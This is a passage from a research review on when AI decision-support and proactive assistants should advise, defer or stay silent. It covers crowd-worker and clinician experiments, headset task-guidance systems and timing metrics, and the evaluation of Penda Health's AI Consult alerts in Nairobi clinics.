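The results might also be due to how the advice was worded, which the experiment can't separate from how rarely it was given. Under the learned policy, the message told people that their prediction was likely to have a high error and advised them to improve it. In the random condition, it only stated the algorithm's estimate. Both conditions presented the algorithm as an assistant and asked people to accept its advice or edit their own prediction. Under constant advice, people saw the estimate and could update their own prediction.

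High acceptance did not guarantee good decisions. People accepted random advice at more than twice the rate of constant advice but scored lower with it, because it was absent in most of the cases where they needed it.

### What crowd workers can show about professionals

The workers saw a few facts about each defendant and received $2 plus a bonus of up to $3. Results from these workers can show that a person's first answer helps predict when advice is useful, and that people respond differently to constant and occasional advice, but Noti and Chen acknowledge that the results can't show how large either effect would be among judges or doctors.

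The biggest difference is probably that a judge or doctor often knows things that aren't in the record, while the workers saw almost the same facts as the algorithm. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied advisers at Georgia State University whose software flagged students at academic risk. They estimated that two out of three of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context the algorithm lacked, such as money troubles or personal circumstances. Passing their statistical test is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it. Still, the result suggests that a professional who disagrees with an algorithm often has a reason.

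A learned policy could still handle this. With enough of an adviser's past decisions, it could learn that this adviser's disagreements tend to be right, even without any information about why. Getting the data is harder. Noti and Chen used only defendants whom judges had released, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have complied. A policy trained on real judges' decisions would also lack outcomes for detained defendants, the ones the judges considered most dangerous.

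### Silence as approval

When a system advises selectively, its silence is also informative. In the earlier prescribing example, the software gave no warning on 884 of 1,000 orders, and only two of those were wrong. An order without a warning therefore had a 0.2% chance of being wrong, compared with 2% for all orders, so a doctor would be right to relax a little. With the stricter setting, which flagged only 70% of bad orders, the chance of an error after silence was 0.6%, nearly three times as high, but the doctor would see the same blank screen.

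People can rely too much on the absence of an alert. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students prescribed drugs for simulated patients. Correct decision support reduced missed errors by 38% to 47% compared with no support, depending on task difficulty and interruptions. Incorrect support increased missed errors by 25% to 33%. This is consistent with students taking the lack of an alert to mean that a prescription was safe, although false alerts about other things may also have distracted them.

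Silence is hard to interpret because systems withhold advice for different reasons. Noti and Chen's policy stays silent when the person is probably right. Other systems stay silent when the AI is probably wrong, so their silence should make the person more careful. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes TeamRules, which withholds advice when the person is less than 50% likely to accept it. A stubborn doctor would be wrong to interpret that silence as agreement, because the system is withholding advice the doctor would probably reject.

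Some people don't realise that an AI assistant has chosen to stay silent. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) gave 16 people an assistant that watched them explore a public database and sometimes offered help. Three of them first took its silence for lag or thought it was waiting for a request. They understood the silence as a choice after seeing a log of moments when the assistant had considered helping but didn't. The log also let people object to those choices, and one participant thought help at one of those moments would have led to an answer sooner.

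### An experiment with random silence

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how abstention, where an AI withholds advice in some cases, affects people's response to later advice. They recruited 600 people online and analysed 455 after exclusions. For each of eight personal finance decisions, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's response, and then kept or changed their answer. Nobody learned whether they or the AI had been right.

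One group received advice on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its help would be highly valuable. This group saw "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random from the third through the sixth. Both groups received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured acceptance.

Among people who rated their own financial skill highly, acceptance was 38.2% after constant advice and 53.3% after selective advice. Among everyone else, it was 73.4% and 68.1%. The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, but the drop among everyone else could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to selective advice, which suggests that their response depended on how skilled they believed they were.

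Selective advice seems to have prevented a decline in how often the confident group accepted advice when their first answers were wrong. In those cases, their acceptance of constant advice fell from 57% early on to 41% later, while their acceptance of selective advice went from 61% to 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this difference to the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's answer against one's own. Confident people did report less of that effort under selective advice, but in the statistical model the reduced effort accounted for only 2.3 percentage points of extra acceptance.

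Selective advice did not raise confident people's trust in the AI's recommendations, so rarity did not seem to work by making the advice more credible. That counts against one version of Noti and Chen's scarcity effect, but people could still respond more to rare advice because they are less tired of it.

The comparison group makes the result harder to interpret. When the selective group received no advice, the constant group received advice to choose another good option, even if their first choice was already good. The constant group therefore faced about three disagreements in the first six decisions, compared with one in the selective group. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that disagreement caused the decline, but they checked this in only 55 confident people. Part of the benefit may have come from removing pointless objections, which a good policy would do anyway.

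Withholding advice also lowered accuracy immediately. Over the four decisions in which the AI sometimes abstained, 83% of people's final answers were right, compared with 91% under constant advice. The AI withheld good advice at random, so a policy that chose better when to abstain would lower accuracy less. But the instructions had given people reason to think that no advice meant they needed no help, and about a quarter of first answers at this stage were wrong.

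### Handing the case to a human

Many AI systems withhold an answer when they are likely to be wrong and leave the case to a person, which researchers call *selective prediction* or *deferral*. Researchers have usually estimated its benefits by combining the AI's answers on some cases with answers that people gave to the rest while working alone. This assumes that people behave the same way when the AI defers to them as they would with no AI involved.

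In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked participants to look for animals in 80 wildlife photographs that an AI had been too uncertain to classify. They varied whether participants knew that the AI had deferred to them and whether participants saw its prediction. Participants were more accurate when they knew about the deferral but did not see the prediction.

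Clinicians responded less well in a preregistered experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. In the experiment, 259 clinicians in nine US states decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, using written cases based on real ones. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, each with its own treatment. Clinicians handled three cases alone and then six with AI. In three of those six, the AI was wrong about at least one condition. One group saw all the AI's predictions, while the other saw "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones and a few correct ones, since no real system would know exactly when it was wrong.

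Clinicians working alone chose correctly 62% of the time on the conditions the AI tended to get wrong. Seeing the AI's wrong predictions reduced this to 50%. Hiding those predictions partly restored their accuracy, but clinicians then failed to give needed treatments more often than they had without AI. The effect was strongest among those who had not used AI in their practice.

Clinicians in the deferral group probably didn't misunderstand the message, since they had to confirm before continuing that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". They still acted as though a missing prediction were evidence against treatment. The deferral message often appeared beside predictions for other conditions, so a condition the AI had marked as likely may have drawn attention away from one it had left blank. Bondi and colleagues' task had only one question per photograph, which may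 be why announcing the deferral helped there.

The clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so fatigue or practice could account for some of the difference. Even so, Jabbour and colleagues note that in acute respiratory failure, failing to treat may do more harm than treating unnecessarily, which is a good reason not to assume that deferral is a safe default.

A system can at least distinguish "checked, no problem found" from "not checked" and "too uncertain to say". A doctor needs to respond differently to each, and a blank space could mean any of them. The clinicians' results suggest that clearer wording won't be enough, so designers also need to measure what people do when the system gives no advice.

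### Few learned policies and little assurance

Learned advising policies are still uncommon in research on AI that adapts to people. Of the 50 works reviewed in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), nine used learned policies to decide when or how to intervene, six used rules or thresholds, and the rest fixed a single form of intervention in advance. Only ten modelled any uncertainty about the person, such as whether they were relying on the AI too much. The review aimed to cover the range of methods rather than every study, so these counts don't show how common learned policies are in practice.

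Almost none of the works dealt with *assurance*, evidence that a policy will stay within acceptable limits once in use. Moghaddam and Alipour ask what a learned policy may do, to whom, and under what uncertainty. Noti and Chen's policy improved the overall score but left more high-risk defendants unflagged. A designer who checked only the score would have approved it, but a limit on false negatives, set beforehand, would have revealed the problem.

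A policy can also change the people it was trained on. Under Noti and Chen's policy, 62.5% of people's first estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's, compared with 52.5% for people who never saw advice. Like a good tutor, the policy advised less often as this share rose over the 50 cases. But the gain in accuracy against what defendants actually did was weak, so people may partly have learned to make estimates that didn't trigger advice. Testing this would require randomized trials over repeated use, and only 11 of the 50 works in the review observed people beyond a single episode.

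Moghaddam and Alipour recommend keeping versions of each policy, testing updates alongside the current policy before switching, and making every change reversible. They also suggest learning only part of the policy. In their example of a factory aisle shared by robots and workers, a fixed rule keeps the robots at a safe distance. A learned policy decides whether a robot should explain its next move, which helps a new operator but only distracts an experienced one. A similar division for prescribing would use a written rule for severe allergies and a learned policy to decide which doctors need the less serious warnings.

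## Timing help during a step-by-step physical task

Prescribing software can wait until a doctor submits an order to check whether a warning is needed, but applying a tourniquet involves no such submission. A system monitoring the task through a headset camera must reassess every second or so whether to speak, and a useful correction may be worthless three seconds later.

Moments that call for a correction are also rare. *YETI (YET to Intervene) Proactive Interventions by Multimodal AI Agents* (Bandyopadhyay, Bahirwani et al., 2025) used HoloAssist, a set of headset recordings in which a human instructor talks someone through jobs such as making coffee or assembling a computer. In the paper's test data, sampled once a second, instructors were correcting a mistake in 142 of 24,537 frames, or 0.6%. At that base rate, only about 5% of the alarms from the 90% accurate detector in the prescribing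 example would be correct.

### From a slack strap to a spoken warning

Suppose a trainee is putting a tourniquet on a bleeding leg. The trainee should wrap the strap around the thigh above the wound, pull it tight, twist a rod until the bleeding stops, lock the rod in its clip and note the time. But the trainee reaches for the rod while the strap is still loose, so the first turns will take up slack instead of squeezing the leg.

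The system first has to work out which step the trainee is on, often while the trainee's hands are covering the strap. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, Bellos, Li and colleagues built an augmented-reality assistant that keeps a graph of the task's steps and directs its vision software to what matters for the current step. A classifier trained on the particular tasks recognised steps more accurately than a general-purpose pipeline, although they tested it in the same surroundings it had trained on. In *Plan, Watch, Recover*, Kundu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) use a planning model to generate descriptions of what the camera should show during each step and after it is done. For the strap, the sign of completion might be webbing flat against the thigh.

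Next the system has to detect a deviation. A hand on the rod is weak evidence of one, since the trainee may only be moving the rod out of the way. *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that accepts a deviation only if consecutive reports from its vision model agree, or if one report matches something the trainee said. The agent treats an earlier instruction as evidence of what the trainee was told, not of what they did. Waiting for a second report should reduce false alarms, but the delay could harm a bleeding patient.

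Many deviations from a procedure do no harm, such as when a trainee checks the clock before touching the strap, though the steps are listed the other way round. When someone does a step out of order or takes too long over one, the assistant that Bellos and colleagues built starts a conversation to find out whether anything is wrong. That is sensible in a kitchen, but when the answer is urgent, asking a question delays it by several seconds.

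Zhao and colleagues call an intervention necessary if the person would otherwise make a mistake, get stuck or lack needed information, and optional if the person would have continued correctly without it. They applied these labels to HoloAssist and to WTaG, a set of recordings of kitchen tasks. The people in WTaG had received the recipe in advance. Only 12.9% of the steps they completed led to a necessary intervention, and their instructors said nothing after 69.6%. In HoloAssist, where people depended on the instructor for each step, 65.9% of completed steps led to a necessary intervention. A system that announces the next step whenever one ends would therefore suit a beginner but repeatedly interrupt someone who has read the instructions and doesn't need the help.

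The system also has to choose when to warn the trainee. If it warns as soon as the trainee's hand moves, the trainee may have been about to tighten the strap anyway. If it waits for several turns of the rod, the trainee has to undo them. It may also have to wait for the trainee to finish talking, as the FLUID agent does before giving an unprompted message.

A delayed message may be out of date by the time the trainee hears it. If the trainee has noticed the slack and started unwinding the rod, a voice saying "pull the strap tight first" only distracts them from the correction they are already making. The FLUID agent discards a waiting message if the evidence for it disappears, its useful period ends, or the person moves on to another step.

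### Cheap triggers, trained watchers and typed messages

Choosing when to intervene takes the least computation if the system ignores what the person is trying to do. YETI, the system that Bandyopadhyay and colleagues built, skips video frames that are nearly identical to the one before, and a small vision model counts the objects in the rest. YETI uses the first few frames to learn what a large change in the count looks like, then proposes an intervention when it finds a similar change later.

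Bandyopadhyay and colleagues tested this on 482 HoloAssist videos, counting a proposal as correct if it fell within a five-second window around one of the instructor's interventions. One version of YETI caught 88% of the interventions, and 42% of its proposals were correct. The strongest of the earlier HoloAssist models, which also used hand and eye tracking, caught 38%, and 48% of its proposals were correct. YETI caught 90% of the interventions that corrected mistakes, but only 12% of its proposals fell near such a correction. Some of the rest fell near a confirmation or a next instruction, so they weren't all useless, but an object count can't show which kind of help the person needs. It would probably miss the slack strap, because the number of objects in view stays the same.

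YETI selects only when to speak, so another system has to work out what to say. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does both. A 4-billion-parameter model receives new observations five times a second and chooses whether to stay silent or respond. A 27-billion-parameter model processes the same scene in the background, so it can answer quickly when the smaller model triggers it. To train the smaller model, Yang and colleagues turned 20,258 videos into 224,268 sequences of decisions, including some where the right choice was to stay silent throughout.

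Kundu and colleagues at Meta trained a single model to watch and speak. Twice a second, it outputs either silence or an interruption with the words to say. The planner that writes the visual cues runs only after an interruption, which saves computation. But if the model stays silent during a mistake, the planner never updates the plan. The researchers tried to prevent this by giving interruptions double weight in training.

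Their main test of mistakes uses 700 videos recorded on smart glasses. Scripts told some of the wearers to skip, swap or reorder steps and then fix the problem. They scored timing with *F1*, which combines positive predictive value with the share of needed interventions that the system makes:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{positive predictive value} \times \text{share caught}}{\text{positive predictive value} + \text{share caught}}$$

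The metric is the geometric mean of two F1 scores, one for speaking and one for staying silent, so a system that always speaks or never speaks scores zero.

Across six datasets, the best untrained model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.51. Kundu and colleagues trained two open models with the planner, and these averaged 0.83 and 0.76. But four of the six datasets had supplied training material. The gain was much smaller on the smart-glasses videos, which had supplied none. The trained models scored 0.68 and 0.57 there, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.57.

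Giving an untrained model a plan could make it worse at flagging mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 interrupted at 72% of the scripted deviations without a plan and at 28% with one that a model had written. Kundu and colleagues think that a plan biases a model towards silence when it should flag a problem. The trained version of Llama 4, one of the two open models, interrupted at 79% of deviations with its own planner and at 99.6% with a perfect plan. The score for its advice on how to recover rose from 2.7 to 4.8 on a five-point scale. Most of that system's remaining difficulty is therefore in the plan. For a standard procedure such as applying a tourniquet, a printed protocol would provide only part of the benefit, because the perfect plan also recorded which step the person had reached.

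The FLUID agent makes the reason for speaking explicit. It creates a candidate message of a particular type, each with its own trigger:

- a correction, when the person makes a mistake that matters
- coaching, when an action begins that needs a certain amount or technique
- a handover to the next step, when the current one is reliably finished
- help with a stall, when the person stays stuck

The agent can then speak the message, hold it or discard it, and it won't repeat a message based on the same evidence during the same visit to a step. For the slack strap, it would create a correction contrasting what the trainee is doing with what the step requires. This arrangement is easier to inspect and repair than a single trained model. If the agent interrupts too often about finished steps, a designer can tighten the rule for those messages without changing how the agent handles corrections.

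### Scoring a warning by the second

Whether a warning is late depends on when it first became possible. In *DIVE*, Chen, Liu and Liu (2026) had four annotators mark the moment each mistake first became visible, and measured a model's delay from that moment. The period for a useful response ends when the person completes the mistaken action, and each response counts as early, on time, late or missed.

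In 164 clips of procedural mistakes, GPT-Realtime-2.1 always responded on time, with an average delay of 0.55 seconds. An AI judge accepted the content of 65% of its responses, so about a third were on time but wrong or unhelpful. Among the openly available models, Qwen3-Omni had the shortest average delay, 1.2 seconds, but responded on time to only 20% of the mistakes. Average delay is misleading by itself because it excludes mistakes the model never mentioned.

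The perfect punctuality result also needs some caution, because Chen and colleagues report on-time responses, content and delay, but not how often interventions were needless. A model that talks for most of a clip has a good chance of saying something in the right few seconds.

Zhao and colleagues mark three moments for each unprompted intervention: the first sign of a problem, the point when the evidence becomes sufficient, and the last point when speaking would still help. In one of their kitchen recordings, the user picks up a fork for a job that needs a knife. The first sign comes at 81.20 seconds, and the fork is clearly identifiable by 82.84 seconds. The instructor starts to object at 83.35 seconds and is still talking when the user reaches for the knife at 85.38 seconds.

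A response at time $t$ that makes the right point scores

$$s(t) = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.7\left(\dfrac{t_{\text{enough}} - t}{t_{\text{enough}} - t_{\text{first}}}\right)^2 & \text{before the evidence is sufficient} \\[2ex] \sqrt{\cos\left(\dfrac{\pi}{2}\cdot\dfrac{t - t_{\text{enough}}}{t_{\text{last}} - t_{\text{enough}}}\right)} & \text{after that} \end{cases}$$

and anything outside the period scores zero. A guess at the first sign of the fork earns 0.3. The instructor's objection earns 0.98. Starting one second later would have earned 0.77, and starting two seconds later only 0.14. The slowest model in DIVE took an average of 9.6 seconds to respond to a mistake, by which time the user would have had the knife in hand for a while.

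Three researchers rated 79 instructor remarks at six possible starting times each to check whether people share this view of timing. A score that fell in a straight line on either side of the best moment correlated with their ratings at 0.83, compared with 0.65 for a score that only recorded whether the remark fell inside the period. Zhao and colleagues then tuned the curved version to the same ratings. The study is small, but it supports the idea that a warning loses value gradually until its deadline.

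The human instructors averaged 0.92 in WTaG and 0.88 in HoloAssist over all the necessary unprompted interventions. No AI system reached 0.07 in either. The FLUID agent scored 0.046 in WTaG and 0.062 in HoloAssist, and Gemini 3.8 Live scored higher in WTaG, at 0.063.

The gap is real but probably exaggerated. Zhao and colleagues set the scoring periods around what the instructors had said, so the instructors were almost bound to score well. A system got no credit for a different but equally useful warning. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an instructor's silence doesn't prove that speaking would have been wrong.

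In a more informative experiment, which compared Gemini with itself, Zhao and colleagues told the model when to speak in the WTaG recordings. Its score for unprompted help rose from 0.063 to 0.259. When they also gave it the type of problem and a description of what had just happened, the score rose to 0.354. So choosing when to speak accounts for a large part of the failure, but the model often said the wrong thing even when it was given the right moment.

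### When restraint is only silence

Yang and colleagues compared systems that were given a general role, such as helping in a household, but weren't told which event to react to. One was Dispider, an earlier system that separates watching, deciding and answering. It made only one unneeded response every 20 minutes, but its F1 score, which also penalizes missed events, was 1.09%.

| System, given only a general role | F1 | Unneeded responses per minute |
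|---|---|---|
| Dispider | 1.09% | 0.05 |
| Yang and colleagues' system | 33.45% | 0.18 |
| Claude | 27.91% | 1.53 |
| LiveStar | 31.98% | 7.65 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.6 | 28.74% | 19.48 |

The low F1 comes from the moments Dispider missed. Suppose people need help 100 times and a system speaks only once, correctly. It has made no unneeded responses and its positive predictive value is 100%, but its F1 is about 2%. When Yang and colleagues told Dispider what to look for, its F1 rose to 10.16%, though it then made 0.9 unneeded responses a minute.

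F1 alone isn't enough to choose between systems either. LiveStar and the system from Yang and colleagues have nearly the same F1, but LiveStar interrupts needlessly about 40 times as often, so a comparison needs both F1 and the rate of needless interruptions.

A system can score well on some measures by never intervening. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues trained a decision tree to detect when an instructor would correct a mistake. It predicted that no frame needed a correction, and was 99.4% accurate because so few did.

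Kundu and colleagues' second score, meant to measure overall usefulness, gives full marks for correct silence and partial marks for an imperfect but well-timed remark. In the smart-glasses videos, silence is correct at 46% of the decision points, so a system that never spoke would score 0.46. One of their trained models, without the planner, also scored 0.46, though it interrupted at only 5.8% of the scripted deviations. Their two full systems detected far more deviations but scored 0.44 and 0.43. Because silence earns credit on this score, Kundu and colleagues also report the stricter timing score.

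It is just as easy to build an agent that talks too much. Zhao and colleagues removed the FLUID agent's rules for unprompted messages and instead asked the same model every two seconds whether to speak. In the WTaG recordings, its unprompted remarks rose from an average of 1.3 a minute to 14.8. More than 60% of them were word-for-word repeats, and the agent talked over 75% of the user's speech, up from 21%. Yet its score for timely, necessary help more than doubled, from 0.046 to 0.119, because the agent's other remarks don't affect that score.

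With the rules, 7.2% of unprompted remarks were correct and well timed, or about one useful remark every ten minutes. Without them, 2% were, or about three every ten minutes. Each extra useful remark therefore came with about 66 extra useless ones. By the earlier expected-value calculation, the version without rules is worth using only if a useful remark does more than 66 times as much good as a useless one does harm. Its value also depends on people still listening, which seems unlikely at 15 interruptions a minute.

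### What happened when people used the systems

Benchmarks that use recorded video can test whether a warning would have come in time, but not whether anyone would have followed it, because the cook in the video reaches for the knife whether or not the model gives a warning. Yang and colleagues also point out that a timely response to recorded video doesn't establish physical benefit.

Bellos and colleagues tested their assistant on 12 university students. Each student made tea, pinwheel sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and applied a tourniquet. They did every task three times: once with only a brief description of the goal, once with step-by-step instructions on paper, and once with the assistant in a HoloLens 2 headset. Bellos and colleagues varied the order at random, for 144 sessions in all. Two annotators judged success and errors from video. The fairest comparison is between first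 attempts, before practice had any effect:

| Help on the first attempt | Tasks completed successfully | Steps with errors | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 20% | 38.8% | 106 seconds |
| Paper instructions | 28.6% | 18.4% | 144 seconds |
| AI assistant | 70% | 16.4% | 187 seconds |

People completed tasks far more often with the assistant than with paper, and Bellos and colleagues report that it raised success on the tourniquet as well. But it hardly changed the share of steps with errors. Perhaps it prevented the few errors that ruin a task and left the minor ones, but the published figures don't separate the two. They also don't include the number of attempts behind each percentage or any significance tests. Two successes in seven attempts would produce the reported success rate of 28.6%, so some of these groups may be very small.

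People took 43 seconds (29%) longer with the assistant than with paper. That delay doesn't matter when making a quesadilla, but it could matter a great deal when treating a severe bleed. The times are averages over all four tasks, so the delay for the tourniquet could be larger or smaller.

The study also doesn't show that good timing caused the improvement, because the assistant combined speech, answers to questions, instructions displayed in the headset and tracking of the person's progress. A headset that read out the next step whenever the person asked might have done as well, but no group used one. Participants rated the assistant's unprompted guidance 3.17 out of 5 and the relevance of its answers 2.67, the lowest of its ratings.

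In the study's comparison of learning, students who had used the assistant first later succeeded without any help in 67% of attempts, compared with 50% for those who had started with paper. Everyone in these groups had practised the task at least once, and with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work.

Williamson, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Using Mixed Reality and Artificial Intelligence for Complex Task Guidance*, built a guidance system for UH-60 Black Hawk helicopter crews. The user wears a headset that projects a virtual cockpit over touchscreens and works through 250 pre-flight steps with no time limit. The simulated helicopter then takes off, and the user may face conflicting heading readings, engine failure, bad weather, or any combination of these. If the user doesn't complete an emergency procedure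 in time, the helicopter crashes.

Tracking steps is much easier here than with a tourniquet because the simulator can report every button press. A planning program compares the user's actions with the procedure, and a language model puts the guidance into words. The headset can also show where to look or display a "ghost hand" over the button to press. The system guides novices throughout, but guides experts only when it predicts they need it.

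The project first recorded 28 flights in a physical cockpit simulator to find out when crews need help. The seven participants were three helicopter pilots, three cockpit-software engineers and an aviation researcher. A forehead sensor estimated their mental workload from blood flow in the front of the brain. Workload consistently rose before people skipped steps or did them out of order, and these errors clustered in three demanding parts of the pre-flight procedure.

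If that pattern holds, a system could offer help before a mistake is visible, which would avoid the time pressure in the fork example. Seven people, only three of them pilots, are too few to show how often workload rises without an error following, and therefore how many interventions would be unnecessary. Williamson and colleagues report that complete novices could carry out the procedures in the simulator with guidance, but say their first studies were too limited to fully test whether the novices had acquired any of the experts' skill.

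## Graded alerts in a clinician's workflow

The headset studies were small. Much larger studies of AI that interrupts people at work come from Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who work on their own after three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda built them a tool called AI Consult, which sends the notes of a visit to a large language model and returns advice. In the first version, clinicians had to ask for advice. The second version checks every visit and interrupts when it finds something serious.

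### Help that clinicians had to request

Version 1 was a button in the medical record that let clinicians request a full review, a one-paragraph summary, a treatment plan or, later, comments on the notes themselves. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that clinicians used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits between February and October 2024, although monthly use rose from 4% to 47%. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that version 1 reached about 60% of visits.

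Clinicians don't seem to have avoided the tool because they disliked it. They rated 31% of its responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. In interviews, some said they reserved it for complex or unclear cases and skipped it when a case looked familiar. That habit saves time, but a missed diagnosis often looks like a familiar case. Obong'o and colleagues concluded that overconfidence will limit the use of any tool that responds only when asked.

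Clinicians who asked for advice didn't always act on it either. Penda's quality team audited 100 responses from version 1 and rated 85 good or outstanding and none harmful. But the team also noted many cases in which clinicians ignored correct, usable feedback.

Long hours may also discourage people from asking for AI advice. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, describes a four-week trial of SHAKED, an optional tool built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the tool. Doctors' use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and each extra hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%. If that effect is constant, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening the tool at the start of a shift has a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight.

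Expert reviewers found 99 of 100 sampled SHAKED outputs appropriate, so bad advice is an unlikely cause of the decline in use. Yesil blames fatigue, but a fuller waiting room late in the shift could have the same effect, and fatigue within a shift doesn't explain why use fell from week to week. Doctors were still much more likely to open the tool for radiology consultations, which suggests that they saved it for cases where they expected it to help most.

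### Green, yellow and red

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with automatic checks. The model reads the notes so far and returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

| Colour | Level of concern | What appears | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | None | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate | A ringing bell | Nothing, but can open it |
| Red | Critical | A pop-up | Read and acknowledge it |

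A red alert interrupts the clinician but is not a hard stop, because the clinician can acknowledge it and carry on without changing anything. A yellow alert is a flag that does not interrupt.

Penda added the two milder colours after testing a version that had only red pop-ups. Many problems were worth mentioning but too small to justify an interruption, so the designers created the yellow alert. When nothing appeared, clinicians kept waiting in case an alert was still coming, so the designers added the green tick.

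Yellow alerts can matter a great deal. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold until a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. A busier clinician could have ignored the alert, but Njeri listened to the boy's heart, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

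### Setting the triggers

AI Consult has to check the notes after the clinician has written enough to assess, but before they have acted. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. After several attempts, the designers settled on running it when a clinician finishes typing in an important field (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications) and moves to another.

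This rule produced a loop of alerts. If a red alert about an earlier field appeared while a clinician was partway through the clinical notes, clicking to acknowledge it counted as leaving the notes. The software then checked the notes, found them incomplete and raised another red alert. Acknowledging that one could set off another. Penda's engineers found the problem in testing and stopped acknowledgements from triggering a check.

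Penda found another problem only after launch, by watching clinicians in every clinic. When many people used the tool at once, its answers arrived too late to be useful. Penda rewrote the code and brought the average wait below three seconds. The designers had chosen GPT-4o partly for its speed, because they decided that a slower model with better reasoning would give its advice too late. Clinicians who wrote up a visit afterwards got warnings about a drug when the patient had already gone to collect it, so Penda coached them to type during the visit.

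### Setting the thresholds

The designers of Penda's AI Consult wrote instructions for the model that define each alert colour and give examples, but nobody at Penda chose a probability above which it should interrupt. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate, lead to a red alert because a clinician can hardly choose tests or make a diagnosis without them.

The same approach produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. Korom and colleagues say the requests were reasonable, but meeting them all would have changed clinicians' note-taking too drastically. Penda loosened the rule. Under the threshold formula, these alerts were often correct but did too little good to justify the work they required. After further changes based on clinicians' feedback, alerts no longer called for tests the clinics didn't offer.

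Written instructions make a language model easier to correct than most learned systems. Penda could change how the model treated missing history by rewriting part of its instructions, much as the Shanghai pharmacists rewrote their rule about nasal spray. But the new wording can affect other alerts in ways that are hard to predict, and without a calibrated probability, no one can calculate how much to change a rule.

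Even with these changes, AI Consult interrupts often. When Penda introduced it, 45% of visits had a red alert on the first check of at least one field. Njeri told NPR that the team may see five or six patients an hour, which would mean a pop-up for two or three of them.

### What doctors found in the notes

Penda gave version 2 to half of its clinicians from January 30 to April 18, 2025, and Korom and colleagues compared the two halves. They describe the work as a quality improvement study, but Penda assigned the clinicians at random within each clinic. Some left before the rollout began, so 57 had the tool and 49 did not. The software also ran for the second group but hid its alerts from them.

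The paper reports 39,849 visits, though its two groups add up to 39,579. 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing that the study involved AI. After a month to settle in, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis, 13% fewer in treatment, 32% fewer in taking the history and 10% fewer in choosing tests.

These are relative reductions from a high starting point. Working back from the published figures, the share of visits in which reviewers found a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29% with AI, and the share with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%. Pairs of doctors who reviewed the same visit agreed on what counted as a treatment error only modestly more often than chance would predict.

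OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the 108 doctors, and helped with the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors work there. The doctors were unaware of the AI, which protects the main comparison from the most obvious bias, but OpenAI's involvement would make an independent replication more valuable than usual.

The alerts alone probably didn't produce the whole improvement. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% less common with AI Consult, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, almost as often as the silent group would have. Penda then began a campaign for these clinicians. Colleagues coached them, managers praised those who used the tool well, and each clinician learned how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they compared with their peers. The share of their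 visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the silent group.

Visits also took longer with AI Consult, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. AI Consult prevented about one treatment error every 14 visits, so preventing each one took roughly 48 extra minutes of clinicians' time, though it also prevented other kinds of errors in that time.

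### Fewer red alerts on the first check

Among clinicians who saw the alerts, the share of visits with a red alert on the first check fell from 45% to 35% over the study. It stayed between 45% and 50% among those who didn't, so changes to the model's instructions can't explain the fall. Korom and colleagues infer that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the software could point them out.

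Clinicians may also have adapted their notes to the software. Their notes grew from about 500 characters to 600, and a fuller note can prevent a red alert without any change in treatment. Alerts about treatment alone also fell, which is better evidence of learning, but the model's assessment of treatment depends partly on what the notes say about the patient.

The colours tracked the reviewing doctors' opinions in three of the four categories. The table gives the share of visits in which the doctors found an error, by the category's colour at the end of the visit. It includes visits where the clinician never saw the colour.

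| Final colour | History | Tests | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33% | 29% | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 23% | 33% | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 15% | 31% | 21% | 34% |

The alert's colour was useless as a guide for tests, and doctors found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended in green. A clinician who treats the green tick as approval will therefore trust it too much.

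### The randomized trial

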